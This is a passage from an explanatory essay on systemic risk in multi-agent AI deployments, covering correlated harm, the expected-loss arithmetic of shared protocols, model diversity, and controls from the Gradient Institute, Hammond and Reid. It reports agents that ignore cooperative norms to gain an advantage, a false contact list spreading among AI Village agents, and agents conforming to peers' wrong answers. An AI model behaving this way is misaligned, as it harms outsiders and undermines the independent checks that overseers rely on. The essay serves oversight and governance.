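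Averages can hide harm to outsiders. Suppose ten services have the same customers, and each overcharges a tenth of them by 10 units. If each service picks those customers at random, a customer loses 10 units on average. If all ten overcharge the same people, those people lose 100 units each and everyone else loses nothing. The total loss is the same in both cases, so researchers have to follow individual people across services to see the difference. Hammond and colleagues warn that small amounts of unfairness can add up in this way even when each system looks acceptable on its own.

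A norm can also protect outsiders at its members' expense. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026, with Harry Law) describes a hypothetical in which 100 fishing boats hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and return with a full catch. The essay argues that well-behaved agents could lose out to agents that ignore the rules in the same way. It offers no data on how often this happens, but it suggests that a norm may need outside enforcement because it benefits outsiders.

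### When a shared protocol stops being worth it

Even a useful convention can become too risky as more agents adopt it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shared protocol saves 2 units on each of 1,000 interactions, a gain of 2,000. It also has a 1% chance of a shared fault that would lose 50,000 units, an expected loss of 500, so the protocol is worth using on average.

At ten times the size, the gain is 20,000. If the damage from the fault grows in proportion to size, it becomes 500,000 and the expected loss is 5,000. The gain would then exceed the expected loss at any size. But if the damage grows with the square of size, it becomes 5,000,000 and the expected loss is 50,000, more than twice the gain.

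| Interactions | Gain | Expected loss, cost in proportion | Expected loss, cost with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

In the last column, the protocol stops paying above 4,000 interactions, although neither the protocol nor the chance of a fault has changed.

The harm from a failure may grow faster than its size when the people affected rely on the same backup. If one shop's customer-service agents stop working, its staff can answer the phones and its customers can go to another shop. Customers lose that second option if every shop's agents stop at once. The harm doesn't necessarily grow with the square of the failure's size, so an operator would have to estimate it from past outages or from drills of different sizes.

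### The case for mixed models

The same example shows what variety can achieve. If the operator divides the 10,000 interactions equally among k systems whose faults are independent, and costs grow with the square of size, the expected loss is

k × 1% × 0.05 × (10,000/k)² = 50,000/k.

With four systems, this is 12,500, which is again less than the gain. If costs grow only in proportion to size, dividing the agents doesn't reduce the expected loss. It replaces a rare large failure with more frequent small ones, but that may still be worth doing if the large one would bankrupt the company.

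Splitting the agents across four protocols would be a bad idea, because agents on different protocols could not understand one another without translation. Agents can often share a message format and still run on different models. If they were divided evenly among four models, a fault in one model would affect only a quarter of them, though a fault in the shared format would still affect them all.

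In practice, different models don't fail independently, so the benefit will be smaller than the formula's estimate. The agents in AI Village came from several companies, but the false contact list still spread among them. Reid and colleagues conclude that diversity can weaken such a cascade but not prevent it.

An operator who mixes models has to test and update each one, and adding a weaker model can raise the group's error rate even if its errors are different. The Gradient Institute accepts that variety may mean less consistency or efficiency. But Reid and colleagues warned in 2025 that choosing one model for a whole organisation exposes everything to a single flaw, even though it can look cautious because one model is easier to test and control. The case for mixing is therefore strongest where agents check one another's work or where a simultaneous failure would be very damaging, and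 weakest for routine tasks with a good backup.

### What overseers should do

The Gradient Institute's 2026 report sets out what different overseers can do. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned it as the first publication of the country's AI Safety Institute. It says explicitly that it makes no policy recommendations, but it lists practical controls for organisations that run agents. Several of them address the problems described here:

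- collect each agent's answer before showing it the others', and vary the order in which agents speak;
- use different models and prompts where the group decides by consensus;
- record who created each shared file and on what evidence;
- regularly check shared facts against a source outside the group.

Collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others' is especially useful because it gives the operator an independent baseline for every decision and still lets the agents learn from one another afterwards.

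The report also recommends Devil's Advocate, distillation and reflection prompts, and Hussain and Nielbo tested similar versions of these. Reflection made agents much less receptive to good advice, and Devil's Advocate, which added a peer with another wrong answer, had no clear benefit. Adding a peer that gave the right answer, however, lowered conformity on the general-knowledge questions from 22.8% to 15.3%. Before relying on such prompts, operators should therefore measure how they affect agents' response to good advice.

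Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend testing in stages, first in simulation, then in an isolated copy of the real system, then in a small pilot, and finally in full use with monitoring. The Gradient Institute also advises organisations that check AI with AI to add human review, fixed rules or judges with different training.

These controls work best when one organisation runs all the agents, because it can change any prompt and read any log. When several organisations share a system, they have to agree on rules. On the open internet, nobody has authority over every agent, and an operator may not know that its agents depend on the same model as everyone else's.

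Hammond and colleagues address more of their advice to governments and developers. They recommend watching for correlated behaviour, introducing model updates gradually, and testing agents from different developers together. Developers may be reluctant to share unreleased models for such tests, so Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help through their AI safety institutes. They also call for public records of which systems depend on the same data, models and tools, and for agent IDs that make monitoring easier. They borrow the idea of automatic circuit breakers from financial markets, where these pause trading when prices move too sharply.

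Responsibility for harm is harder to settle. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent could reasonably have foreseen what it did, the law might hold neither liable. Where several agents contributed, courts could use joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the full amount from any responsible party. The victim would not have to prove which agent started a cascade, but someone would still have to be liable for at least one of the agents.
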